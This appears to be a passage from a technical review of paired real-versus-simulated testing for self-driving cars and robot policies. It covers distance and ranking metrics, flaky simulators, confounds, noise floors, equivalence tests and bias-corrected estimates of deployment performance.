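To remove the timing error, the researchers read the actual timing from the logs of four track runs and re-simulated each run five times, restoring the usual order in which the real run is the seed episode. They compared the paths using the *Skorokhod distance*, which is the largest deviation at any moment, with a metre and a second counted equally. The real path was 5 to 11 units from its simulations, while repeated simulations of the same run were only 1 to 4 units apart. Averaged over the whole drive, the distances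 were much smaller, about 1 between real and simulated paths and about 0.3 between simulations, so the paths were close for most of the drive but far apart at the worst moment. The simulated car turned visibly more sharply, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope poorly. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to give guarantees about the real car.

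### A model car and its digital twin

A smaller car allowed Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) to run far more pairs in *Mind the Gap!*. They used a Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale model car, on an 11-metre indoor track. They also built a copy of the room and track in the Unity game engine around a photograph of the real track. Three neural networks (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch) each steered the car for 50 laps on both the real and the simulated track without leaving the road.

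In these ordinary laps, the networks gave statistically indistinguishable steering commands in the simulator and on the physical car. But the car's position in the lane differed for all three networks, and the physical car took a less smooth path. Real images are noisier, and real motors respond with a delay that the simulator left out. A tester who compared only the steering commands would have wrongly concluded that behaviour carried over from the simulator to the physical car. The physical car's position was not directly available, so the researchers estimated it from the camera images with another neural network, whose average error was 2.3 centimetres, or 4% of the road's width.

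They then degraded the camera images during the drive with 19 effects, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five strengths. Testing three networks this way gave 285 pairs of one-lap runs. Each run got a severity score based on whether the car left the road, whether it got back on, and how early it failed. The score was the same on the physical track and in simulation in 165 pairs (58%), worse on the track in 76 and worse in simulation in 44.

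The size of the average gap depends on the outcome measured. The car completed 88 of the 285 simulated laps without leaving the road, and 79 of the real ones, a difference of three percentage points. It left the road for good in 152 simulated laps and 191 real ones, a difference of 14 points.

Another 36 pairs tested adversarial attacks, which add a faint pattern to every image to make the network steer the wrong way. The severity was the same in 20 of these pairs and worse in simulation in the other 16. The simulator therefore understated the effect of ordinary image faults and overstated the effect of deliberate attacks, so no single correction could fix both.

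The pairing has a serious flaw. Stocco and colleagues trained a separate copy of each network for each world, on 30 laps that a person had driven there, so the two runs in a pair used the same kind of network with different learned weights. Some of the difference in failures may therefore come from the training data rather than from testing in simulation. They could have checked this by also running the physically trained networks in the simulator, though these might have driven badly on images unlike any in their training data.

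### How small differences grow in closed loop

In a closed-loop simulation, a small error carries over from one moment to the next. If a simulated truck travels 1% too fast because of a slight error in its engine model, then at 25 metres per second it will be five metres ahead of the real truck after 20 seconds. This often does no harm. Feedback also removes errors, since lane keeping steers a truck back towards the middle of its lane and distance control restores its gap to the vehicle in front.

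Small differences between a real run and its simulation cause trouble when the software has to choose between actions. A difference of five metres may decide whether a truck merges in front of a car or behind it, and after that the two runs have little in common. Fremont and colleagues observed something similar in their track tests, where Apollo's most common fault was switching back and forth between yielding to the pedestrian and passing. Near such a choice, a small difference in timing can determine whether a run is safe.

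Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, lists several places where a simulated truck drive can start to go wrong, including the behaviour of other road users, the simulated sensor data, computing delays and gear changes that the vehicle model leaves out. Raquel Urtasun founded Waabi, a company that develops self-driving trucks, and the post describes how Waabi tests its simulator, Waabi World, by what it calls *pair-setting*. According to Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Waabi rewinds the recording of a real drive to a chosen moment, copies the frozen scene into the simulator and lets it run on. From that moment the loop is closed. The same release of the driving software that drove the real truck controls the simulated one, and the surrounding traffic reacts to it, typically for some tens of seconds. Waabi then compares the two paths:

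realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Waabi reports an average score of 99.7%. The score measures how closely the simulated truck's path follows the real one, not how real the images look or how well simulation predicts collisions or near misses. Waabi computed the score for its own simulator, and Urtasun's post mentions no outside check. The post also omits the number of pairs, how Waabi chose them, and the spread and worst case of the scores.

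The post also doesn't explain what the distance is relative to, which makes the score hard to interpret. If it is relative to the distance travelled, a truck that covers 500 metres in 20 seconds can score 99.7% with an average error of 1.5 metres. An error of that size is trivial along the lane, but sideways it is nearly half a lane. On the same reading, a truck that holds its lane at a steady speed would score close to 100% in almost any simulator. The five drives that Urtasun shows scored between 99.0% and 99.8%. All are lane changes, exits or merges that went smoothly, so they provide little evidence about emergencies, which are the main reason for simulating.

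### The same path for different reasons

Urtasun makes a good argument for using pairs. Developers often compare overall statistics, such as how frequently a truck brakes hard in simulation and on the road. These can agree even if the software brakes for falsely detected pedestrians in the simulator and for scraps of tyre on a real highway. Pairing exposes the difference because a hard brake in one run has to match a hard brake in the same scene in the other.

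A weaker version of the problem remains within each pair, because the two runs can match for different reasons. A truck may slow down at the same spot in both, on the road because it has detected a stopped vehicle and in the simulator because a smear in the rendering resembles an obstacle. The paths match, but the simulated truck may not slow down for a stopped vehicle in a scene without the smear. Two cars can also both drive past a pedestrian, one because it detected the person and judged the distance safe, the other because it detected nothing.

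A tester has to look at the stages before the steering command to tell these cases apart. Fremont and colleagues replayed their track data through a tool that displays what Apollo had detected, predicted and planned. Before the collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another unsafe run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car, and poor planning caused the other four unsafe runs. Logging the same stages in the simulated runs would show whether matching paths came from matching decisions, much as detection agreement does for perception alone.

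Urtasun told Tech Brew (2025) that matching paths across very many realistic situations would basically prove that simulation and the real world do not differ. Such matches would be strong evidence for situations like those already recorded. For rare events, a company has few or no real runs to compare with simulated ones, so it would still have to assume that the simulator is equally good there.

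### Correlation and ranking errors in robot tests

Robot laboratories usually run several policies in both worlds and ask whether simulation puts them in the right order. The most common measure is the *Pearson correlation*. If policy *i* has a real success rate *Y*ᵢ and a simulated success rate *S*ᵢ, and *Ȳ* and *S̄* are the averages over all policies, then

*r* = Σ(*S*ᵢ − *S̄*)(*Y*ᵢ − *Ȳ*) / √[Σ(*S*ᵢ − *S̄*)² · Σ(*Y*ᵢ − *Ȳ*)²]

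The correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, whatever its height or slope. Li and colleagues point out two weaknesses that matter even when the correlation is used only to rank policies. It drops if the simulator gets the order right but stretches part of the scale, and it becomes unstable if the policies are about equally good, because much of its value is then due to chance.

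Their alternative, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), has this formula in the same notation:

violation(*i*, *j*) = |*Y*ᵢ − *Y*ⱼ| if simulation orders the two wrongly, and 0 otherwise

MMRV = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(*i*, *j*)

Suppose three policies have real success rates of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.30. If the simulated ranking swaps the first two, their worst violations are 0.05 each and the third has none, so MMRV is 0.033. If it instead puts the weakest policy first and keeps the other two in order, the worst violations are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.50, and MMRV is 0.48. Subtracting 0.20 from every simulated score would change neither MMRV nor the Pearson correlation.

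SIMPLER dates from 2024. The simulator and the policies that Li and colleagues ran in it are now mainly of historical interest, but later studies still use their protocol. For six policies on tasks with a Google robot, simulated and real performance had an average correlation of 0.924 and an MMRV of 0.056. Li and colleagues also ranked the policies by how closely they reproduced recorded demonstrations, an open-loop measure that needs no simulator. This measure did worse, with a correlation of 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375.

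To get these results, Li and colleagues pasted photographs of the real room behind the simulated objects, copied real surface textures onto the objects and the arm, and adjusted the simulated joints until recorded commands produced the recorded movements. Matching only part of the scene's appearance could widen the gap between real and simulated success rates. On the drawer tasks, the gap averaged 27 points with no visual matching, 33 when the drawer and arm matched but the background did not, and 14 when everything matched. They suspect that a policy performs poorly when parts of a scene look inconsistent with each other.

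### Robot studies from 2026

*DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) uses reconstruction for a robot arm. It starts with a short video of the workspace from a handheld camera. The software uses Gaussian splatting to turn the video into a cloud of small coloured blobs, then aligns the cloud with the robot by finding the arm in the video. This reconstruction supplies only the appearance, while a separate physics program moves the arm and the objects on a plain surface.

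Three policies were tested on two tasks, putting a block into a bowl and placing two pieces of plastic or real fruit on a plate, with 15 trials per policy and task and the same object positions in simulation and reality. Simulated success was 7 to 14 points lower than real success, except for one policy on the fruit task, which had the same low success rate in both. Simulation ranked the policies in the same order as the real trials on both tasks, with an MMRV of zero and correlations of 0.98 and 0.99.

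These correlations are less conclusive than they sound, because a simulator that ordered three policies at random would get the order right one time in six. The offset is also based on few trials. One trial in 15 is worth 6.7 points, so most of the differences amount to one or two trials. All five nonzero differences have the same sign, however, which would happen by chance one time in 16. The result is good enough for Sato and colleagues, who wanted to know whether the reconstruction was a reasonable place to produce training data.

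The video simulator in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, by contrast, mostly overestimated success rates slightly. It uses a neural network rather than a physics program. The network learns from about 600 recorded episodes per task to predict the next camera image from the robot's last movements. The researchers tested policies from 20 starting positions per task, all drawn from the range the network had learned from, so simulated and real success rates may not match as closely for new arrangements of objects.

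*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports a larger comparison of five *vision-language-action models* in three simulators and on a real arm. These models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The nine tasks included picking up objects and opening and closing things. The researchers varied the appearance of the scene, the positions of objects, the wording of the instruction, or the object itself, and ran 20 simulated trials and 5 real ones for each model, task and kind of change. The table gives averages over the kinds of change each simulator supports.

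| Simulator | Rank correlation | Pearson correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| REALM, models fine-tuned in it | 0.875 | 0.878 | 0.015 |

SIMPLER's correlation of 0.924 in its own tests fell to 0.402 with other models, other tasks and a different robot, so a simulator's high correlation in one set-up does not guarantee a high one in another. The differences between the simulators are also less certain than the three decimal places imply. With five models, swapping two models next to each other in the ranking lowers a rank correlation by 0.1. Each real success rate is based on 45 trials per kind of change, so the standard error is about seven percentage points for a model that succeeds half the time, and the real ranking of similar models is uncertain.

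The researchers also asked which changes hurt the models' performance most. On the real arm, unfamiliar objects hurt it most, followed by new positions, while changes in appearance and wording mattered less. The top two were the same in REALM. In VLA-Arena, new positions hurt performance most by far, and SIMPLER had no test with unfamiliar objects. This part of the comparison is only loosely matched, because each simulator that tested unfamiliar objects used its own set.

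Fine-tuning the models on a few demonstrations recorded in REALM improved the agreement (last row). Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the models' sensitivity to the different changes matched reality less well than with no fine-tuning, perhaps because they had begun to memorise the simulated tasks. The researchers picked the best number by comparing it with the same real trials, so selection may explain part of the improvement, as with the small gaps in Virtual KITTI. The fine-tuned models also may not be the ones that ran on the real arm, because one round of real trials over the four kinds of change takes 900 runs, and the reported total of 1,115 leaves too few for a second full round.

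### Level, ranking or changed condition

The robot studies mainly test whether simulation ranks systems correctly, and some of the driving results bear on this too. The three networks on the model car completed 38, 32 and 18 clean laps with degraded images in simulation, and 29, 27 and 23 on the track. The order was the same, but the gap between best and worst shrank from 20 laps to 6. PETR and BEVFormer were practically tied in mAP on real photographs, while BEVFormer led by nine points on renderings. A developer who chose BEVFormer based on the simulated result would have lost almost nothing, but would have greatly overestimated its advantage. The track tests at GoMentum and Waabi's score each cover only one driving program, so they cannot show whether simulation would rank two programs correctly.

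The detection scores and DREAM's success rates were lower in simulation than in reality, while results from the learned video simulator were mostly too high. The gap between simulated and real results in one simulator therefore can't be used to predict the gap in another. The GoMentum runs show how closely simulated values match real ones for one manoeuvre, and Waabi's score shows this for the truck's path but not for any safety outcome.

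The model car tests and SIMPLER's tests with new table surfaces both produced all four scores needed to answer the changed-condition question, but the model car tests were flawed because they used different networks in the real and simulated worlds. Lindström and colleagues' tests with sideways camera shifts did not produce all four scores, because no real car had recorded the shifted view.

If a simulator were always wrong by the same amount, a tester could still use it to estimate a failure rate by measuring the error on a few pairs and correcting for it. Statistical methods such as SureSim and Sim2Val are based on this idea. The errors in the paired studies were less regular. DREAM's error ranged from 0 to 14 points across policies and tasks, and the model car's error had opposite signs for image faults and deliberate attacks.

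## Design choices and confounds

A team can use a measured gap to correct its simulated results only if the gap comes from the simulator. It may instead come from the way the team chose, built, ran or scored the pairs. A *confound* is any difference between the two halves of a pair, other than the one under study, that can produce a gap or hide one. Most confounds come from a few decisions the team makes before the first run.

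### Which half comes first

Most paired studies start with a real recording, but Fremont and colleagues simulated first. That order lets a team find dangerous situations without exposing anyone to them. But some cases fail in simulation by chance or because of a quirk of the simulator, and those failures will not recur on the track. If the team picks cases because they failed in simulation, the track tests will look safer than the simulations, even if reality and simulation are equally dangerous on average.

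*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) reports this effect in both directions with two commercial driving simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. A search program varied the movements of a car and a pedestrian until the car hit the pedestrian or nearly did. It collected 400 such critical cases in each simulator, and the researchers then ran each set in the other simulator. In Pro-SiVIC, 275 of the PreScan cases were still critical, and in PreScan, 276 of the Pro-SiVIC cases were, so each simulator looked more dangerous than the other on the cases it had supplied.

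A team can avoid this by choosing cases without looking at either score. If it has to select failures, it should run the chosen cases again in simulation and use only the new scores. This removes the part of the effect due to chance. The remaining gap applies to the selected cases but not to ordinary ones.

### Which episodes get a twin

The safest way to choose seed episodes is to draw them at random from real use, before anyone considers how hard they will be to copy. For the ChatGPT study by Williams and colleagues, OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. Users who refuse may ask for different things, so the gap may differ for them. Evaluators outside the company can seldom draw a sample because, as OpenAI notes, laboratories usually cannot share private conversations.

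Even a random sample of episodes becomes biased if only the easily copied ones get twins. Lindström and colleagues, for example, left out night and heavy rain, and Fremont and colleagues left out one group of unsafe simulated cases because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them. Simulators are probably least accurate in the scenes that are hardest to copy, so this selection usually makes the gap look too small. The team can check for this by listing every episode it drew and comparing the real scores of those with and without a twin. It can also build rough twins for a few randomly chosen excluded episodes to see whether their gap is larger.

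### Matching the start or the whole course

If a team matches only the starting state of the real and simulated scenarios, small differences between them can grow as they run. The resulting gap in behaviour includes all the consequences of the simulator's errors, which is what someone predicting real behaviour needs to know, but it is hard to tell from the gap where those errors began.

Matching the whole course of a run, including the system's actions, tests the simulation but not the system's choices. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes *offline replay error*, for which a tester sends the commands recorded on a real robot to a simulated one and measures how far the two paths drift apart. The control program makes no decisions during the replay, so the drift comes from the simulated physics or from a mismatch at the start. A small error does not show that the program would have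 chosen the same commands from simulated camera images. Williams and colleagues combine the two approaches by fixing the prefix and letting the system choose its response.

Matching even the starting scene takes more work than it seems. Borg and colleagues removed the buildings and the pedestrian's shadow from the PreScan scene so that they could copy it into Pro-SiVIC. The two scenes still differed. The default pedestrian was a man who swung his arms in one simulator and a woman who pumped hers like a sprinter in the other, and mountains hid the horizon in only one.

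### How many times to run each half

A test is *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing has been changed. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reported significant variation between repeated runs in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin later ran 220 standard CARLA scenarios ten times each with one driving program (*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*). In 96 of them (43.6%), the number of safety violations differed between runs. In one scenario, a neighbouring car sometimes pulled ahead and cut in, causing a severe crash, and sometimes stayed behind and caused a milder one. In 217 scenarios, repeated runs differed within the first three sets of sensor readings, so most of the variation began with how CARLA set up the scene.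 In another simulator, MetaDrive, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky, though the driving program was different and the scenes were simpler.

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found a similarly wide range. They tested five combinations of simulator and driving program, again running each test ten times. Depending on the combination and the safety requirement, between 0% and 74% of the tests passed in some runs and failed in others.

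Results can vary between runs even in a perfectly repeatable simulator, because the system under test may behave randomly. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) gives the example of lift-control software that uses a randomised search and may therefore send the lifts to different floors each time. Language models also usually generate text partly at random.

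Real runs of the same scenario also vary. Fremont and colleagues ran one of their cases five times on the track, and the car's closest approach to the pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, compared with 4.8 metres in simulation. If they had run it only once on the track, they could have reported that the real car came 1.4 metres closer than the simulated one, or that it stayed 9.6 metres further away.

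### Measuring the noise floor

To separate the gap from this variation, a team needs a *noise floor*, which is the amount of disagreement between runs that differ only by chance. It gets one by repeating some real episodes and some simulated twins with nothing changed. For a pass-or-fail score, let *p* be the probability of failure in one real scene and *q* the probability in its twin. If the runs are independent, two real runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), two simulated runs with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), and a real and a simulated run with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average of the two same-world probabilities from the mixed one gives

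*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) − *p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*) = (*p* − *q*)²

If the system fails half the time in both reality and simulation, 50% of the mixed pairs disagree and 50% of the repeats do too, so the excess is zero. If it fails 70% of the time in reality and 30% in simulation, 58% of the mixed pairs disagree and 42% of the repeats do. The excess of 0.16 is the square of the true difference in failure rates, 0.4. Without the repeats, a tester would see only 50% disagreement in the first case and 58% in the second, and would have little reason to suspect that the simulator's failure rate was accurate in the first case but off by 40 percentage points in the second.

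The excess also keeps opposite errors from cancelling when averaged. If a simulator is 20 points too high by day and 20 points too low by night, the excess is 0.04 in both conditions. The average excess is therefore 0.04, and its square root is 0.2, or 20 points.

The team needs to repeat both the real and the simulated runs because results may vary much more in one than in the other. *GPUSimBench* (2026), a test suite for robot simulators, measures how much the results of identical simulated runs vary, and separately how far those results are from those of 16 repeated real trials. Fremont and colleagues could repeat only the simulated runs exactly, because they started the dummy by hand on the track. Part of the distance they measured between real and simulated paths may therefore be ordinary variation between real drives.

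Repeats of a real test are rarely identical because the light and traffic change. This variation raises the noise floor and makes the simulator look better than it is. A conversation with a user happens only once, but a tester can give the model the same opening repeatedly.

How the team summarises the repeats also affects the comparison. If one half of a matched pair has more runs than the other, their averages are still comparable, but their worst cases are not. Amini and colleagues compared random searches that ran each test once with searches that ran it ten times and kept the worst result. With a driving program called Pylot, the single runs revealed 19 failures to keep clear of other vehicles and the repeated runs 66. A team that kept the worst of ten simulated runs but made only one real drive would therefore find a large gap between simulation and reality even with a perfect simulator.

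Some researchers discard flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) did so, and 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky. Discarding them tends to remove close calls, where a small error in the simulator matters most. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found only one that broke the laws of physics, when the streets disappeared from under the car. The others showed unstable control or normal driving that varied slightly between runs, and the researchers argue for keeping them. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking at least 30 scenarios with ten runs each before the main experiment. This check takes about 25 hours if each run lasts five minutes.

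### When two simulators disagree

Two simulators can give similar totals and still disagree about many of the individual cases. Borg and colleagues tested PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians, and called a critical case *unsafe* if PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian. Their search found 229 unsafe cases among 400 in PreScan and 236 among 400 in Pro-SiVIC. When they ran the PreScan cases in Pro-SiVIC, only 78 of the 229 unsafe cases were still unsafe and 38 of the 171 safe cases became unsafe, so 189 of the 400 verdicts changed. The agreement was much better when they ran the Pro-SiVIC cases in PreScan, where 212 of the 236 unsafe cases stayed unsafe and all the safe ones stayed safe.

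An average over the PreScan cases would hide part of this disagreement. The number of unsafe cases fell by 113, from 229 to 116, because 151 cases changed from unsafe to safe and 38 changed from safe to unsafe. Counting the changes in each direction is a simple check for such cancellation, as long as the team compares the counts with the noise floor.

Other researchers use agreement between simulators as a sign that a result is reliable. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) hypothesizes that tests are less flaky when two simulators agree on the result. In *Two is Better Than One* (2023), two general-purpose simulators combined predicted a lane-keeping program's failures on a digital twin better than either alone. But the digital twin was also a simulation, so the result does not show how well the pair would predict failures on a real road. Two simulators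 may also agree on the wrong answer because they share an error, such as rain that never blurs the camera lens.

### Who scores the two halves

A simulator stores the exact position of everything in the scene, but in the real world a team has to measure positions, with some error. Stocco and colleagues, for example, had exact lane positions for the simulated car but only camera-based estimates for the physical one. *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) compared how 18 people crossed a street in front of an automated car at a real crosswalk and in a virtual copy. People were more cautious in the virtual street, but the researchers recorded them there with motion sensors, and on the real street with a camera on the car that took ten pictures a second. Such a camera can time the start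 of a step only to within about a tenth of a second, so very small timing differences could come from the equipment.

Labels cause a similar problem. Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift*, recorded automated race cars with laser scanners and recreated the same races in a simulator, with every car in the same place. They labelled the real scans automatically from GPS data that were not synchronised with the scanner, and in one frame the label was about 0.8 metres off. A correct detection can then count as wrong, so label errors tend to lower the real score and make the simulator look too easy. The researchers think this contributed to the low real score at long range, which was 16.3%, compared with 89.5% in simulation. Uneven labels probably affected Virtual KITTI too.

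One check is to measure the simulated half with the same instrument used for the real half. For instance, Stocco and colleagues' estimator could process images from the simulated car, whose true position is known. When people or models assign the scores, the same grader should score both halves without being told which is which. The scoring software may also be unreliable. CARLA 0.9.15 has a known fault in its collision detection, and Osikowicz and colleagues suspect this fault explains some of the flaky collision results.

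### Tuning, training and updates

A team that tunes its simulator or its system on the pairs it uses to measure the gap will understate the gap, as happened with Virtual KITTI. In their survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore record separately which real data was used to build a simulation and which was used to judge it. A fair test uses pairs that were not used for tuning, preferably from other streets and other days, because moments from the same drive are too alike.

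Training on the seed episodes can inflate a system's scores. If the simulated twin exactly replays the recording, a system that has memorised the recording scores too high on both, so the gap stays small. If the twin looks different from the recording, only the real score rises, which makes the simulator seem harder than it is. To check for this, the team can compare gaps on episodes recorded before and after the system's training cutoff.

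Training in the simulator has the opposite effect. Huch and colleagues trained the detector PointRCNN on either the real or the simulated scans and tested each version on both. The table gives the detector's average precision in percent, averaged over five training runs because training is partly random.

| Training data | Real test scans | Simulated test scans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real scans | 52.0 | 62.5 | −10.6 |
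| Simulated scans | 38.2 | 96.8 | −58.6 |

The races and the simulator were the same in both rows, but the gap was more than five times as large for the detector trained on simulated scans. A developer who trains and tests a system in the same simulator should expect it to perform better there than in the real world.

Software, hardware or users may also change between the real run and the simulated one, which can cause error in either direction. Fremont and colleagues ran the driving program on different computers in the car and in the simulation, which may have changed its timing. In the Pro-SiVIC tests, PeVi ran too slowly and missed about one message in five, so Borg and colleagues ran each scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result. People also get used to a task, so Martín Serrano and colleagues shuffled the order of the crossing tasks for each participant to keep practice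 from favouring any one task. The best protection is to keep the software version the same and alternate real and simulated runs. If that is impossible, the team can repeat a few of the earliest runs at the end and check whether the scores have changed.

### Finding the cause of a gap

Even without confounds, a team can't tell from a gap alone which part of the simulator is wrong. Fremont and colleagues list four possible sources of the gap they found: the starting conditions, the physics, the sensor data and the timing of the computers. A team has to change such causes separately to tell them apart.

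Suppose a delivery robot completes 80% of its trips in a real town but only 50% in a simulator with invented street scenes. The 30-point difference could come from the scenes or from the simulator's sensors and physics. To separate the two, the team copies the town scenes into the simulator and stages the invented scenes on a real street.

| | Real environment | Simulated environment |
|---|---|---|
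| Town scenes | 80% | 74% |
| Invented scenes | 65% | 50% |

Replacing only the environment lowers the success rate by 6 points in the town scenes, and replacing only the scenes lowers it by 15 points on the real street. Together these account for 21 of the 30 points. The other 9 are an *interaction*, because the simulated environment lowers success by 15 points in the invented scenes but by only 6 in the town scenes. Perhaps the invented scenes contain many glass doors, which the simulator renders badly. How much of the 30 points is due to the environment therefore depends on which scenes are used to measure its effect.

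Matched pairs built from real seeds measure only the 6 points. A team that used this figure to correct the simulated score for the invented scenes would predict 56%, but the real rate is 65%. Estimating an interaction also takes a lot of data. With 100 independent trips for each of the four figures, the standard error of the interaction would be about nine points, as large as the interaction.

Huch and colleagues followed the same logic. They point out that comparing simulated scans with unrelated real ones cannot distinguish a bad sensor model from a difference in scenes, so they matched the scenes and changed one feature of the simulated scanner at a time. Adding random errors of about 2 centimetres to the simulated distances raised the simulation-trained detector's score on real scans from 38.2% to 41.6%, closing about a quarter of the gap with the detector trained on real scans. Deleting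 20% of the points, to imitate laser beams that never return, made the score slightly worse. The lack of noise in the simulation therefore explains part of the gap. Missing points may still matter, because real scanners lose them mainly on dark or distant surfaces rather than evenly.

Lambertenghi and colleagues list six parts of a driving test that can each be real or simulated: the scene, the other road users, the sensing, the positioning, the car's mechanics and the computer that runs the software. Testing all 64 combinations is impractical, so teams usually change only the parts they suspect of affecting the results. Williams and colleagues also separate sources of error in their forecast for the model GPT-5.4.

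### Showing that a gap is small

Borg and colleagues ran 40 searches in each simulator, found no statistically significant difference in the overall quality of the results, and concluded that the quality was comparable. They may be right, but a non-significant difference is weak evidence, since a small sample can miss a large difference.

An *equivalence test* requires evidence that the gap is small. The team first sets a margin, the largest gap it could ignore in its decision, such as five percentage points. After the runs, it calculates a 90% confidence interval for the average gap and calls the halves equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a gap of −5 or lower and one to rule out +5 or higher.

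Suppose the average gap is −1 point and the gaps of individual pairs have a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Pairs | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −8.7 to 6.7 | No | Not shown |
| 200 | −3.3 to 1.3 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | −1.7 to −0.3 | Yes | Yes |

The team finds no gap between behavior in the real and simulated scenarios when it uses 20 pairs, but that is too few to show that any gap is small. With 2,000 pairs, it shows that a gap exists but is too small to matter.

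The team has to choose the equivalence margin before it sees the results, because afterwards it could pick one just wide enough to pass. The margin should depend on the decision the results will inform. A five-point gap may be harmless when a robot succeeds 80% of the time, but not when a chatbot misbehaves in one conversation in a thousand. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average, so the team should set a margin for each important condition and test each one separately.

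## Estimating the deployment average and the number of pairs needed

Once a team has removed the confounds, it can report the average gap as the simulator's error or use it to correct the score from a much larger set of simulations. Either way, the team needs to know how far the average over a few pairs may be from the average over all of deployment.

### The variance of a paired difference

Let *μ*_Y and *μ*_S be the average real and simulated scores over every episode that deployment might produce, and let *σ*_Y and *σ*_S be the standard deviations of those scores. The gap in one pair departs from the average gap by (*Y* − *μ*_Y) − (*S* − *μ*_S). Squaring this and averaging over episodes gives

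Var(*Y* − *S*) = *σ*_Y² + *σ*_S² − 2*rσ*_Y*σ*_S

where *r* is the correlation between the real and simulated scores. Averaging over *n* independent pairs divides the variance by *n*, and the square root of the result is the standard error of the average gap.

If the team ran the real and simulated tests on unrelated episodes, the term with *r* would disappear. When both sets of scores have the same standard deviation *σ*, the variance is 2*σ*²(1 − *r*)/*n* with pairing and 2*σ*²/*n* without it. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it by 90%. If the correlation is negative, pairing increases the variance. The same formula applies when researchers put one set of questions to two language models, so *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends computing the difference on each question.

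### The five Virtual KITTI pairs

Gaidon and colleagues published tracking scores for their five cloned driving videos without standard errors, but readers can calculate the standard errors from the scores. The tracker DP-MCF had the following MOTA scores, in percent.

| Scene | Real *Y* | Clone *S* | Gap *Y* − *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded city street | 73.9 | 73.1 | 0.8 |
| Road to an intersection | 72.5 | 74.0 | −1.5 |
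| Intersection, stationary camera | 88.3 | 88.3 | 0.0 |
| Forest road | 93.0 | 93.7 | −0.7 |
| Motorway | 81.0 | 82.0 | −1.0 |
| Average | 81.74 | 82.22 | −0.48 |
| Standard deviation | 8.9 | 8.9 | 0.9 |

The standard error of the average gap is 0.9/√5, or about 0.40 points. With only five pairs, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about −1.6 to 0.6. Treating the videos as ten unrelated ones would give a standard error of 5.6 points and an interval from about −13 to 13. Pairing helps this much because the correlation between the real and cloned scores is 0.995. Without pairing, a standard error of 0.40 would require nearly 1,000 real videos and as many clones.

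This interval is too optimistic, because the researchers tuned the tracker on these same pairs.

The sample size is also five, although the five clones contain about 2,100 frames. Neighbouring frames show the same cars and trees, so a second frame adds little information, and more frames from one forest road can't show how the gap varies between roads. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, likewise counts a robot's run of 1,000 steps as one trial.

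Five pairs were enough to detect some gaps but not others. The fit of the boxes was 6.8 points worse on the clones (interval 1.1 to 12.5), so that difference is unlikely to be chance. The share of mostly tracked cars fell further, by 10 points, but the gap varied so much between scenes that its interval runs from −6 to 26.

### Correcting a simulated average

Suppose a team has *n* pairs and *N* further simulations without a real half. The *bias-corrected* estimate of the deployment average is

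average of the *N* simulated scores + average of *Y* − *S* over the *n* pairs

For example, a robot succeeds in 72% of 1,000 extra simulations. In 100 matched pairs, it succeeds 66 times in reality and 70 times in simulation, so the average gap (real minus simulated) is −4 points and the corrected estimate is 68%. This is higher than the 66% from the real trials alone because the paired scenes were slightly harder than average, as indicated by the robot's lower success rate on them in simulation (70% rather than 72%).

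The estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is. The extra simulations estimate *μ*_S, the pairs estimate *μ*_Y − *μ*_S, and *μ*_S cancels in the sum. A bad simulator makes the estimate noisier instead, because the variance is

*σ*_S²/*N* + Var(*Y* − *S*)/*n*

More simulations shrink the first term, but only more pairs shrink the second.

Statisticians call this method *prediction-powered inference*, after *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which used machine-learning predictions in place of simulations. The formula is older. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that survey statisticians call it the difference estimator. Robotics researchers use it too. For example, *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) draws the paired scenes at random from the same pool as the other scenes.

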